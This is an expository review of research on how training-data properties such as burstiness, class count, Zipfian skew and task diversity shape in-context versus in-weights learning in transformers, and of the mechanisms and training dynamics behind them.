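# How the 2022 burstiness findings of Stephanie C. Y. Chan and colleagues influenced research on in-context learning

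## The 2022 experiments on burstiness and rare classes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, in a stack of layers. Its characteristic operation is attention, in which the network computes how relevant the other items in view are to each item and blends in information from the relevant ones. Relevance depends on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. A training algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. Most large language models are transformers trained to predict the next piece of a text.

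In-context learning (ICL) is the use of examples in the current input to solve a task, without changing the model's weights. For example, someone might give a language model six film reviews, each labeled "foo" or "bar", and then a seventh with no label. A model capable of ICL can infer what the labels mean from the first six reviews, but it doesn't retain that inference once the input is gone. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, as when a model supplies the capital of France. IWL is slow because an association usually has to appear many times in training before the weights store it.

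Before large language models existed, researchers could already produce ICL deliberately through meta-training. They trained a model on a long series of small tasks, with new items or reshuffled labels each time, so that only the examples in view could give the answer. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 proved able to learn from examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated where this ability comes from when nobody trains for it. The eight researchers, mostly at DeepMind, considered two possible explanations. One was the architecture, because transformers had just displaced recurrent networks when ICL appeared, and the other was the statistical properties of the training data.

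Chan and colleagues' suspicion about the data started from burstiness, the tendency of an item to recur in clusters. A rare surname may be absent from a thousand news articles and then occur nine times in one. A reader who doesn't remember the name from earlier reading can look back a few lines, and meta-training artificially creates roughly the same situation. But words also keep fairly stable meanings from one text to the next, as labels do in ordinary supervised training. In slides for a talk on the work, Chan and colleagues described training on natural data as perhaps an "interpolation" between meta-training and supervised training.

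### A task with two solutions

To test this, they needed data whose statistics they could control, so they could not use real text. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people, and treated each character as a class. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by an integer label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. The transformer had 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. It was trained together with a small image-recognition network that processed the images first.

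Each class kept the same label throughout training, which is the main difference from meta-training. A network can therefore in principle succeed by memorising all the labels and ignoring the eight examples.

Chan and colleagues mixed two kinds of sequence, bursty and non-bursty. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples. A second class also appeared three times, as a distractor, so that the network could not score well just by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the images came at random from all classes. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears among the eight examples in only about one in 200 such sequences, so the network nearly always has to answer from stored knowledge. The researchers controlled burstiness by varying the share of bursty sequences, written P(bursty).

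Two tests, run repeatedly during training, told the strategies apart:

- **The ICL test** used characters the network had never seen. Two new classes appeared four times each, and the experimenters randomly labelled one of them 0 and the other 1, afresh in every sequence. They compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance was 1/2 and picking either label blindly gained nothing.
- **The IWL test** used trained characters with their usual labels, but left the query's class out of the eight examples. The network had to choose among all the labels it knew, which put chance at about 1/1,600.

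On a bursty training sequence, the network gets the same answer whether it copies the label from a matching example or recalls it from memory. Training on such sequences therefore penalises neither strategy, and the ability the network ends up with reflects a bias that the data and the architecture jointly produce. Chan and colleagues called it a "bias" because neither strategy is the correct one.

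The ICL test was somewhat stricter than it looks because the labels 0 and 1 had belonged to two particular characters throughout training. The network had to set aside those associations to apply the labels to unfamiliar characters. However, the test never required a network to handle a label it had not seen in training, a limit that Chan and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested building new labels out of familiar parts, as language models build words out of fragments.

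### Which properties of the data favoured in-context learning

Training with more bursty sequences improved in-context learning (ICL) and weakened in-weights learning (IWL). In some runs, models showed ICL early in training and then relied more on IWL. Researchers later studied this shift as a topic of its own.

Chan and colleagues also raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 while holding P(bursty) at 0.9, and ICL improved while IWL declined. IWL declined partly because each class comes up less often when there are more classes, which gives the network fewer chances to memorise it. But even after equal numbers of exposures per class, the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to reach similar levels of IWL. To go beyond the size of Omniglot, they rotated the images in quarter turns and mirrored them, which multiplied the number of classes by eight, to 12,800. ICL improved again.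 This last result is harder to interpret because some characters look the same after a turn or a reflection. A circle, for example, would carry several labels, and that by itself pushes a network towards ICL.

Chan and colleagues showed this in a separate experiment, in which each class had several possible labels. They picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout that sequence, much as a word with several senses tends to keep one sense within a document. ICL was stronger when each class had more labels, because memory can at best narrow the answer down to a list, while the examples in the sequence show which label applies.

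Within-class variation is how much the examples of one class differ from each other. The researchers were surprised to find that increasing it tended to raise ICL and lower IWL. At the low end, each class was a single, unchanging image. In between, they added new random pixel noise to that image each time it was shown. At the high end, they used all 20 drawings of the class. Variation also made the classes harder to recognise, which limited both kinds of learning, and the full set of drawings was the hardest condition. Apparently variation obstructs memorising more than it obstructs comparing two images in the same sequence.

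In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of classes in these experiments. Intuitively, looking back at the context rarely helps without bursts, and a network can memorise all the classes when there are only 100. However, all classes were equally frequent at this stage, so adding classes always made each one rarer. The experiments therefore don't separate the effect of having many classes from the effect of each class being rare.

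Chan and colleagues also ran the ICL test with characters from training, randomly relabelled, instead of new ones. Accuracy was only slightly higher. They took this as evidence against the view, then gaining support, that language models merely retrieve examples from training when they seem to learn from a prompt. The inference is sound for their small networks, but for language models the result shows only that suitable data *can* produce genuine ICL. Chan and colleagues list what their set-up left out: symbols instead of images, prediction of every next item instead of one final query, and meanings that depend on context.

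### A skewed distribution and the coexistence of both kinds

So far, every gain in ICL had come at the expense of IWL, and no network kept both. Language models plainly have both. Chan and colleagues guessed that the missing ingredient was skew in the frequencies of the classes. Word frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the item of rank x is proportional to 1/x^α:

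p(X = x) ∝ 1/x^α

The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all classes are equally common, and as α grows, a few classes make up more and more of the data.

With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the probability of drawing a class is the reciprocal of its rank divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12,800, which is about 10.03. The most common class therefore accounts for about 10% of all draws, and the top ten together account for about 29%. The class of rank 10,000 comes up about once in 100,000 draws, compared with once in 12,800 if all classes were equally frequent. Roughly nine classes in ten are rarer than they would be under an even distribution, but together they still account for nearly a quarter of the draws. A network trained on this data sees a few characters often enough to memorise them easily, but it also regularly sees characters that are almost new to it.

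The results, again with P(bursty) at 0.9, followed that logic. With no skew, the network showed strong ICL and no IWL. With more skew, ICL fell, and IWL for the ten most common classes rose. Near α = 1, the network kept a high level of both. At α = 3, even IWL for the ten most common classes declined, because the top three made up 97% of the data. Chan and colleagues called it intriguing that natural languages also have exponents close to 1, but warned that the best value may shift with the training regime. Their caution was justified, because nothing in the set-up ties the exponent they found to that of English. They describe the match as a coincidence in the paper's caption.

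The coexistence has two qualifications. One is that it covers only the common classes. Accuracy on the remaining 12,790, which the researchers grouped together as rare, stayed at chance for every exponent. So the network remembered the head of the distribution and used context for the tail; it never memorised the rare classes themselves. (The grouping is coarse. If the test drew evenly from that group, a network that had learned every class from rank 11 to rank 100 would still score under 1%.)

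The other qualification is in the paper's appendix. When Chan and colleagues scored the ICL test over all possible labels, rather than just 0 and 1, the networks trained at α = 1 did noticeably worse, though still well above chance. They gave labels from the context less often, but chose well when limited to the two labels in the context. The networks therefore had both abilities, but training had not settled which one would determine the output.

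### Recurrent networks and other architectures

The remaining candidate was the architecture. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state, so it lacks the direct access to earlier items that attention provides. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain recurrent network (RNN) and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that regulate what the state keeps. The data had 1,600 classes and P(bursty) of 0.9. They tried 15 combinations of learning rate and warm-up for each of the three types of network at each of two depths, 90 runs in all. The transformers acquired ICL, but the recurrent networks never rose above chance on it. The transformers also matched or slightly beat the recurrent networks on IWL, so the recurrent networks' failure at ICL was not simply a result of favouring memorisation.

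Chan and colleagues described the networks as matched in size. The match was loose at 12 layers, where the LSTM had about 628,000 parameters and the transformer had 831,000, and closer at two layers. Even the 12-layer gap seems unlikely to explain the LSTM's complete failure.

LSTMs can learn from a few Omniglot examples when trained specifically to do so. In *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023), every run of a plain LSTM converged on few-shot Omniglot when the network received the examples as a batch, while feeding them in one by one made training less stable. The 2022 claim is narrower and concerns whether ICL emerges when memorising would also work.

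Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, tested that claim much more widely, on thirteen architectures. (Their introduction swaps two earlier papers. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks failed at image classification, and Sang Michael Xie and colleagues found ICL in LSTMs trained on artificial language.) Their main finding, that all thirteen can learn in context, comes from associative recall, linear regression and sorting points into clusters. Each input in those tasks is a new problem that a model can solve only through ICL, not memorisation, so these results do not bear on the 2022 claim.

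Lee and colleagues repeated the Omniglot experiment with 1,512 training runs of up to 100,000 steps each. When no sequences were bursty, no architecture developed ICL, which agrees with the 2022 paper. At P(bursty) = 0.9, the setting Chan and colleagues had used, the results for recurrent networks differed from those in the 2022 paper. The table gives the ICL test accuracy of the best run for several architectures, where chance is 0.50. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM, GPT-2 and Llama 2 are transformer designs, and Mamba is a newer alternative to attention.

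| Architecture | After 30,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Mamba | 0.92 | 0.93 |

So "never" was too strong, but the exception is modest. The RNN and the LSTM, the two types that Chan and colleagues had tried, got about two thirds of the answers right at their peak, and the ability had almost disappeared by the end. The GRU, which was not in the 2022 comparison, did best. These are also the luckiest runs of a large sweep. Averaged over all runs, the recurrent networks failed, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to "luck with our hyperparameter sweep". The 2022 study had 30 runs each for the RNN and the LSTM, so it could easily have missed something so rare. When every sequence was bursty, the best recurrent runs held up better, with the GRU at 0.87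 and the LSTM at 0.71 after 70,000 steps, but the average run still favoured memorising.

The larger sweep undermines a simple division between transformers and other architectures. Mamba and two other alternatives to attention, Hyena and H3, acquired ICL readily on the bursty data. RetNet, another alternative, had been among the best on the tasks where ICL was the only option, yet it developed ICL on the image task in just 2 of 108 runs. An architecture's ability to learn in context is evidently distinct from its tendency to do so. The two transformers also differed. With half the sequences bursty, the Llama 2 design tended strongly towards ICL and the GPT-2 design did not. Lee and colleagues suspected that this difference came from how each design encodes the positions of items. Llama 2 rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position, while GPT-2 adds a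 learned vector for each position. They did not test that explanation on the image task with otherwise identical networks.

The Omniglot test is still in use. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to two ways of building deep transformers. A grown model starts shallow and gains depth during training by duplicating its own layers, while a looped model passes its data through the same layers several times. With fixed labels and only bursty sequences, both kept more ICL than an ordinary 12-layer transformer over 40 million training steps, and both showed less IWL. However, an ordinary four-layer transformer scored about the same as the grown model on both tests, so the grown model's advantage may come more from starting shallow than from growing.

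## How the two kinds of learning form and compete in small networks

The 2022 experiments linked properties of the data to the ability a network ended up with, but did not show what happened inside the network, which is difficult to analyse in a 12-layer transformer. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, used a much smaller network that showed the same effects. It has two attention layers with one attention head each (a head is a unit that computes attention), followed by a three-layer classifier that outputs the label.

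Reddy also replaced the handwritten characters with points in a 63-dimensional space. Each class has a random centre μ, and each item in the class is that centre plus random noise η:

item = (μ + εη)/√(1 + ε²)

The parameter ε sets the within-class variation, and the denominator keeps all items at about the same length. A sequence has N = 8 item-label pairs, followed by a target item whose label the network has to predict. The K classes share only L = 32 labels, whereas in the 2022 experiments each class normally had its own. B is the number of items from one class in a bursty sequence, p_B is the share of bursty sequences, and α is the exponent of the Zipfian distribution.

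Most of the 2022 results reappeared in Reddy's experiments. ICL improved and IWL declined as Reddy raised B, K or ε. At α = 1 the network acquired both, though it again stored only the common classes in its weights. But whenever p_B was below 1, the network ended up with IWL, while Chan and colleagues had found strong ICL at 0.9. Reddy explains that ICL doesn't work on the non-bursty sequences, so a network relying on it can always reduce its loss further. The two findings may be compatible, since Reddy was describing where training converged and the 2022 runs stopped early.

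Reddy mixed in sequences of new classes with random labels, so that only a network capable of both kinds of learning could reach zero loss. The same two-layer network then learned both, so limited capacity does not explain the trade-off.

### The steps of an induction head

Reddy traced ICL in this network to an induction head, a circuit that Catherine Olsson and colleagues had linked to ICL in language models in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed. If "Harriet Quimby" appears in a text and "Harriet" comes up again, the circuit predicts "Quimby", even if the name never occurred in training. In Reddy's task it takes four operations:

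1. In the first layer, each label attends to the token just before it, which is the item it belongs to. This uses position only.
2. The first layer copies the item's content to the label's position. The copy goes into a separate part of the vector, a "buffer", so it does not overwrite the label.
3. In the second layer, the target attends to the label whose buffer matches the target's own content.
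4. The second layer copies that label to the target's position, where the classifier reads it.

The circuit needs two layers because a label at first carries no information about the item beside it.

ICL accuracy in these networks rose slowly and then jumped. Before the jump, attention in the first layer was spread evenly over the sequence. Afterwards, both attention patterns from the list were in place. To test whether the circuit was enough to explain the data effects, Reddy built a reduced model whose attention layers could implement only that circuit. One parameter, β₁, controls attention to the previous token, and another, *a*, controls how the target is matched to the buffers. (Reddy writes *a* as α, which is also the symbol for the Zipf exponent.) With the deep classifier on top, this model reproduced every effect of the data distribution that the full network had shown, so an induction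 head and a classifier are enough to explain the effects of burstiness and the other properties in this task.

### Why the onset is sudden

With 32 labels, a blind guess is right 3.1% of the time. A network that picks at random among the eight labels in view is right 12.5% of the time, without any idea which label goes with which item. Reddy found that networks learned this crude strategy during the slow phase, and he wrote down a simplified loss to show why the jump follows:

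loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = a·e^β₁/(e^β₁ + N)

Here z is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the scores of the other labels in the context, and z′ is its margin over the labels absent from the context. The new parameter ξ measures how well the classifier recognises a label that attention has copied to it. The three parameters belong to successive stages of the network, and each appears in the formula for the next. Reddy calls this structure three nested logits, where a logit is a score before it is converted into a probability.

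Suppose all three parameters start at zero. The loss is then log 32, or about 3.47. The gradient for *a* contains ξ as a factor, and the gradient for β₁ contains both ξ and *a*, so neither parameter moves at first. Only ξ does, with a gradient of size

(L − N)/(L(2N + 1)) = 24/(32 × 17) ≈ 0.044

As ξ grows, z′ rises and the network assigns less probability to labels absent from the context, while z stays at zero because attention is still uniform. The loss moves towards log 8, about 2.08, the loss from guessing among the labels in the context. But a larger ξ also produces a gradient for *a*, and a larger *a* produces one for β₁. Growth in each parameter strengthens the gradients for the others, and the loss drops abruptly, which Reddy describes as a cliff.

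If L = N, every label always appears in the context, so the crude strategy doesn't help. The initial gradient is zero, so training starts on a saddle point, from which small fluctuations can lead either to the induction head or to a poor solution. Reddy tested this case in the three-parameter version of his reduced model, with eight labels and eight pairs, and two of six runs learned ICL while the other four got stuck. The full network also learned ICL reliably only when L was larger than N.

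The formula explains the suddenness but not the trade-off, because it leaves out IWL. It also assumes that each class occurs once per sequence. Reddy warns that large models may not need the slow phase, since some of them use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, which could start ξ closer to its learned value.

### A race that should have a permanent winner

For the trade-off, Reddy proposed that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds until the loss is near zero. More classes and more within-class variation make classification harder, which slows IWL. Burstiness puts more demonstrations in view, which speeds up ICL. Whichever solution gets there first removes most of the loss, and the other stops improving because there is little left to learn from. (Nguyen and Reddy later developed this idea in a model with separate circuits.)

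The same reasoning applies to the Zipfian case. At α = 1, the network memorises the common classes early, while the rare ones still contribute enough to the loss to drive ICL. Once ICL handles the rare classes, IWL stops improving. With a much steeper distribution, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for ICL to form. Reddy offered the race as a potential explanation, and it fits his results well. It also implies that once ICL has formed and become dominant on fully bursty data, it should persist.

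Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning (ICL) often fades with further training. The 2022 runs had stopped at 5×10⁵ training steps, before ICL reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer network for up to 5×10⁷ steps, using 1,600 classes and only bursty sequences. ICL rose, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when the training data included non-bursty sequences, which ICL could not solve. In the 2023 runs, ICL faded even though it could solve every training sequence.

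Some properties of the data changed the timing:

- More classes gave a higher peak and a slower decline.
- More images per class, from 10 up to 20, also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 sustained ICL better than 1,600 classes of 160.
- A Zipfian distribution with exponent 1 delayed the peak considerably, and the decline after it was gentle. With exponent 2, ICL never appeared.

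Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. ICL faded sooner when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA language models.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. At moderate strengths, ICL stopped declining for as long as the runs lasted, which suggests that the ICL solution needs smaller weights than the competing solution. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. The regularised networks also had little or no IWL, so regularisation did not preserve both abilities. The coexistence that Chan and colleagues had reported at exponent 1 now looked like a stage of training that researchers could preserve only by stopping training at the right time.

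### What replaces in-context learning

Reddy saw no fading in his own simulations. He suggested that the 2023 study had used a much larger network and finite training data, and that larger networks might slowly memorise the data until ICL degraded. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues partly tested this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). They trained a network of only two attention layers on sequences of two image–label pairs and a query. ICL still emerged and faded, so the effect does not require a large network. Their network was tiny, though it had eight heads per layer to Reddy's one. It also learned from a fixed set of images, 20 for each of 12,800 classes, so the experiment does not test whether fading depends on finite training data.

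This network switched to a strategy that neither of the standard 2022 tests could identify. When the correct label was absent from the context, the trained network was right only 0.08% of the time. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, and the context contained no image of the query's class, the network chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time. It recalled which label belonged to the query, but could output that label only by copying it from the context. Singh and colleagues called this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

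CIWL and ICL use the same second-layer heads, which compare the query with information stored at each label's position and copy the best-matching label to the output. The two strategies differ in what the first layer stores there. During the ICL phase, first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it, as in Reddy's induction head, so the query is matched against that image. Later, under CIWL, the same layer attends from each label to itself. The label's position then probably holds something like a typical image of the label's class, though the researchers could not verify this directly.

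They tested what each layer does by swapping parts of the network between different points in training. Once the second layer had formed, replacing it with its final version hardly changed the network's behaviour. Freezing the first layer during training stopped the strategy from changing further, so the switch happens in that layer.

Sharing also helps ICL form. When the labels were reshuffled in every sequence, so that only ICL could work, a fresh network got stuck on a long plateau, but a network whose second layer came from one that had finished learning CIWL learned quickly. This adds cooperation to Reddy's race, in which the two solutions develop independently. The word "coopetition" in the title refers to this mix of cooperation and competition. However, once a network had fully learned CIWL, further training on bursty data did not produce ICL. This may explain why ICL did not appear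 in the 2022 experiments with few classes, where CIWL forms quickly.

Why does ICL lose in the end if it can solve every training sequence? Singh and colleagues captured their answer in a toy loss, which in outline is

loss = (E_ICL + μ) × E_CIWL + a penalty for having both first-layer patterns

where each E is the remaining error of one strategy. If μ = 0, perfecting either strategy brings the product to zero, and the faster one wins for good, much as in Reddy's account. If μ is even slightly above zero, perfect ICL still leaves some loss, which CIWL can remove. CIWL therefore keeps improving slowly and eventually displaces ICL.

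They suspected that ICL's small disadvantage came from the matching, because ICL has to compare the query with a different drawing of the same character, whereas CIWL compares it with a label that never changes. So they trained networks on sequences in which the matching context image was an exact copy of the query. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, but that comparison is weaker because ICL had not faded completely by the end of the ordinary run.

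This result can be reconciled with the 2022 finding that within-class variation helps ICL, because variation across sequences has a different effect from variation within a sequence. The classes in the matched experiment still had 20 drawings each, which makes them hard to memorise and gives ICL time to form. The researchers removed only the difference between the query and its match in the same sequence, and that difference puts ICL at a disadvantage later. The steeper declines with more images per class in 2023 also support this explanation.

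It may also explain why Reddy saw no fading. At his usual setting of ε = 0.1, two items of the same class have a correlation of about 0.99, so his context items were nearly exact copies of the target. Neither he nor Singh and colleagues tested this explanation.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transience more generally, for models trained on a finite set of tasks. In its theory, the simplest terms of the solution that memorises the training tasks are close to the general solution. A model fits these terms first, so it generalises for a time before it fits the rest and memorises the tasks.

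### How repetition speeds up the circuit

Reddy's race assumes that burstiness makes ICL form faster. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured by how much. (Stephanie Chan is one of the four authors, in an advisory role.) They began with a simple model that must learn which token in a sequence of length T matters, and how to compute the answer from it. Attention is uniform at first, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of it. If the token occurs B times, its share is B/T and the learning signal is stronger. With tokens of dimension d, the initial plateau lasts for a time proportional to

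T√d/B

In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau shrank more slowly with repetition, roughly as B to the power −0.8, so doubling the repetition cut it by about 43% instead of 50%.

Zucchet and colleagues then studied associative recall, in which a network sees pairs of tokens and must complete one of them, which requires an induction head. Repetition within the sequence made this ability emerge up to four times sooner, and asking about certain tokens more often across sequences made it emerge up to twice as soon. Too much repetition was harmful, because a network can then do well in training by answering with the most frequent value in the sequence. The distractor class had blocked this shortcut in the 2022 experiments.

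The time to emergence also grew with the number of pairs in the context, to the power 2.25. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result, that an induction head takes time proportional to N² to form when the context has N pairs. The head's three parameters correspond to Reddy's ξ, *a* and β₁, and they emerge in that order. The proof holds for a simplified network in which nothing else can be learned, all parameters start at zero and the query always matches the last pair. Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that burstiness may work by shortening the effective context.

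In July 2026, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues proved in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that burstiness strengthens the gradient that builds the ICL circuit. If the relevant pair appears b times among n pairs, this gradient is b times as large as with one appearance, up to a relative error of order b/n. Each copy contributes the same signal, and the irrelevant pairs contribute nothing on average.

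The theorem applies to a two-layer network with one head per layer, in which the maps that copy information are fixed in advance. It also assumes that the irrelevant tokens are so rare that they never repeat, and that n grows without limit while b stays fixed. The 2022 sequences were far from that limit. Three of their eight pairs were relevant, so b/n was 0.375 and the error term could be large.

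A companion result, Theorem 2, describes what happens to ICL when IWL has formed first. It multiplies the ICL gradient by

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

where f_r is the frequency of rare tokens and f_v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. In the main text, Musat and colleagues write that these two quantities reduce the gradient. Their formula and proof show the opposite. IWL removes the ICL gradient only on sequences it can already solve, which are those with a common token and its usual partner. On all other sequences the gradient survives. With f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0, a tenth of it is left, and raising f_r to 0.5 leaves half. If f_v then goes up to 0.2, the share is 0.6.

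On this reading, the theorem agrees with the 2022 results on rare classes. It does not apply to the drawings, even though the paper calls f_v within-class variability. A common token with several possible partners corresponds to a class in the 2022 experiment that gave each class several labels.

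## Task diversity in regression and the choice between memorising and generalising

The experiments described so far used classification, in which a network labels an item. Other researchers asked a similar question with linear regression, because they can then calculate the best possible prediction and compare it with a trained network's. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of regression problems and tested them on new ones.

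Raventós and colleagues started from a theory that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, not from the 2022 burstiness paper, which they cite only among related work. According to the 2021 theory, a model learns a range of tasks during training, then uses Bayesian reasoning to infer from the examples in its input which of those tasks it has been given. If ICL is nothing more than that, a model should do badly on tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

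### Two reference predictors

A task here is a vector w of D numbers, and each example is an input x with a target y:

y = w·x + noise

The researchers drew M task vectors from a normal distribution before training and reused them throughout. M is the task diversity. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a single task, with fresh inputs and noise every time. In most runs D was 8 and the noise variance σ² was 0.25. They tested on new task vectors drawn from the same distribution.

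Two predictors mark the extremes of what a network could learn. The discrete minimum mean squared error estimator (dMMSE) is the Bayesian estimator for someone who knows the M training tasks and assumes that there are no others. It averages those tasks, weighting each one by how well it fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/(2σ²))

Ridge regression is the best estimator if the task could be any vector from the normal distribution. It fits the examples directly and shrinks the result towards zero to allow for noise:

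ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y holds their targets, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the training data contained only two one-dimensional tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, with noise variance 0.25. A new task has w = 0.5, and its first example has no noise, with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The prediction from w = +1 is off by 0.5 and the prediction from w = −1 is off by 1.5, so the two tasks are weighted in the ratio e^(−0.5) to e^(−4.5), or about 55 to 1. dMMSE therefore estimates w at about 0.96, while ridge regression gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. After ten such examples, dMMSE estimates about 1.00 and ridge regression about 0.49. Further examples bring ridge regression closer to the true value of 0.5 but make dMMSE more certain that w is +1.

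dMMSE does better than ridge on a training task. If the true w is +1, then after one noiseless example with x = 1 and y = 1, dMMSE estimates w as 0.999 and ridge estimates it as 0.80. dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that minimised its loss perfectly would behave like dMMSE and do badly on new tasks.

### The task diversity threshold

The base transformer had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like dMMSE and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behaviour gradually approached that of ridge regression. It then beat dMMSE on new tasks, although its training loss was higher than dMMSE's.

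The sharper change appeared when Raventós and colleagues gave the network more data per task, by using larger batches or training for longer. The extra data favoured memorising up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), but beyond it brought the network closer to ridge regression. This happened even though each of the 32,768 tasks already came up about 3,900 times in the shortest runs. A smaller four-layer model had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

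The small model's learning curves show why extra data had opposite effects below and above the threshold. Below it, the network first approached ridge regression, came closest at a time that grew roughly with the square root of M, and then moved towards dMMSE, so extra data took it further from ridge regression. Above the threshold, the network did not turn towards dMMSE even after two million steps with batches of 512, and extra data only brought it closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues concluded that the networks above the threshold were not simply undertrained, and suggested that some implicit regularisation in training keeps them from memorising.

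To check whether the network was just memorising imprecisely, they also blurred each training task in dMMSE into a small cloud, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version.

The threshold depended on the problem and on the network:

- **Dimension.** It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for D = 8, 16 and 32, so it grew about linearly. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with D, which makes this increase modest.
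- **Weight decay.** Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, but it also made the predictions worse.
- **Model size.** Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold. Making the base model wider had no effect.

Generalising does not always reduce accuracy on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose features are fixed, with a learner that learns its features. With more tasks, the kernel learner got better on new tasks but worse on training tasks, while the main effect on the feature learner was better performance on new tasks.

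### How tasks compare with classes

M plays a role similar to the number of classes in the 2022 experiments, where more classes strengthened ICL. In both designs, a higher number means the network has more items to store and trains on each one less often.

Every regression sequence holds a single task, so all its examples are relevant and burstiness never varies. The task-diversity threshold therefore provides no evidence about burstiness. All M tasks are also equally common.

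"Memorising" also has a different meaning here. IWL in the 2022 experiments needs only the query, whereas dMMSE uses the examples to infer which stored task they come from, so it is a kind of ICL in the broad sense of the term. Raventós and colleagues were interested in ICL of new tasks, which dMMSE cannot do well when M is small.

The number of tasks is only one way to measure diversity. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead counted the directions that groups of tasks do not share. By this measure, a thousand nearly parallel task vectors would not count as diverse, despite their number. In their model, more diversity of this kind shortened the initial plateau in training and improved generalisation.

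### Learning speed or limited capacity

An obvious explanation for the threshold is that a network generalises when it lacks the capacity to memorise more. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this on a simplified version of the 2022 classification task. They generated a set of items, gave each a fixed label of +1 or −1, and put 100 labelled items in each context, always including an exact copy of the query. A network with one attention layer and a three-layer classifier switched from IWL to ICL when the full set contained about 10,000 items.

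Their theory models Reddy's race mathematically with two separate parts whose scores are added together: a classifier that memorises labels and an attention layer that copies them from the context. The attention layer initially learns at a rate proportional to c/N, where c is the average probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. As the classifier memorises, c falls and ICL develops more slowly. If c gets close enough to zero before ICL has developed, ICL never forms.

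The time ICL needs is proportional to N. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time needed to memorise K items separately and found that it grows as K^0.7. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

So doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. In the full network, the measured exponent was 1.41. Given enough time, the classifier could also memorise as many as 50,000 items, well above the threshold, so capacity was not the constraint. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights either learned ICL fairly early or never learned it, as expected of a race.

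The theory explains the effect of Zipfian data much as Reddy had, arguing that rare items leave some error from which ICL can be learned. It applies this explanation to Zipf exponents of 1 or less. Its weakest assumption is that the two parts are separate, since Singh and colleagues later found that the two strategies they studied shared a layer. Nguyen and Reddy also acknowledge that capacity could determine the outcome in other networks.

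### A gate between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, started directly from the 2022 findings. (Bryan Chan is a different researcher from Stephanie Chan.) They modelled the network as a mixture:

prediction = α × in-weights prediction + (1 − α) × in-context prediction

The gate α can take a different value for every input, and training moves it towards whichever predictor has the lower error there. The in-weights predictor keeps a separate entry for each item. With C possible labels, its excess error after n encounters with an item is about

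(C − 1)/2 × log(n)/n

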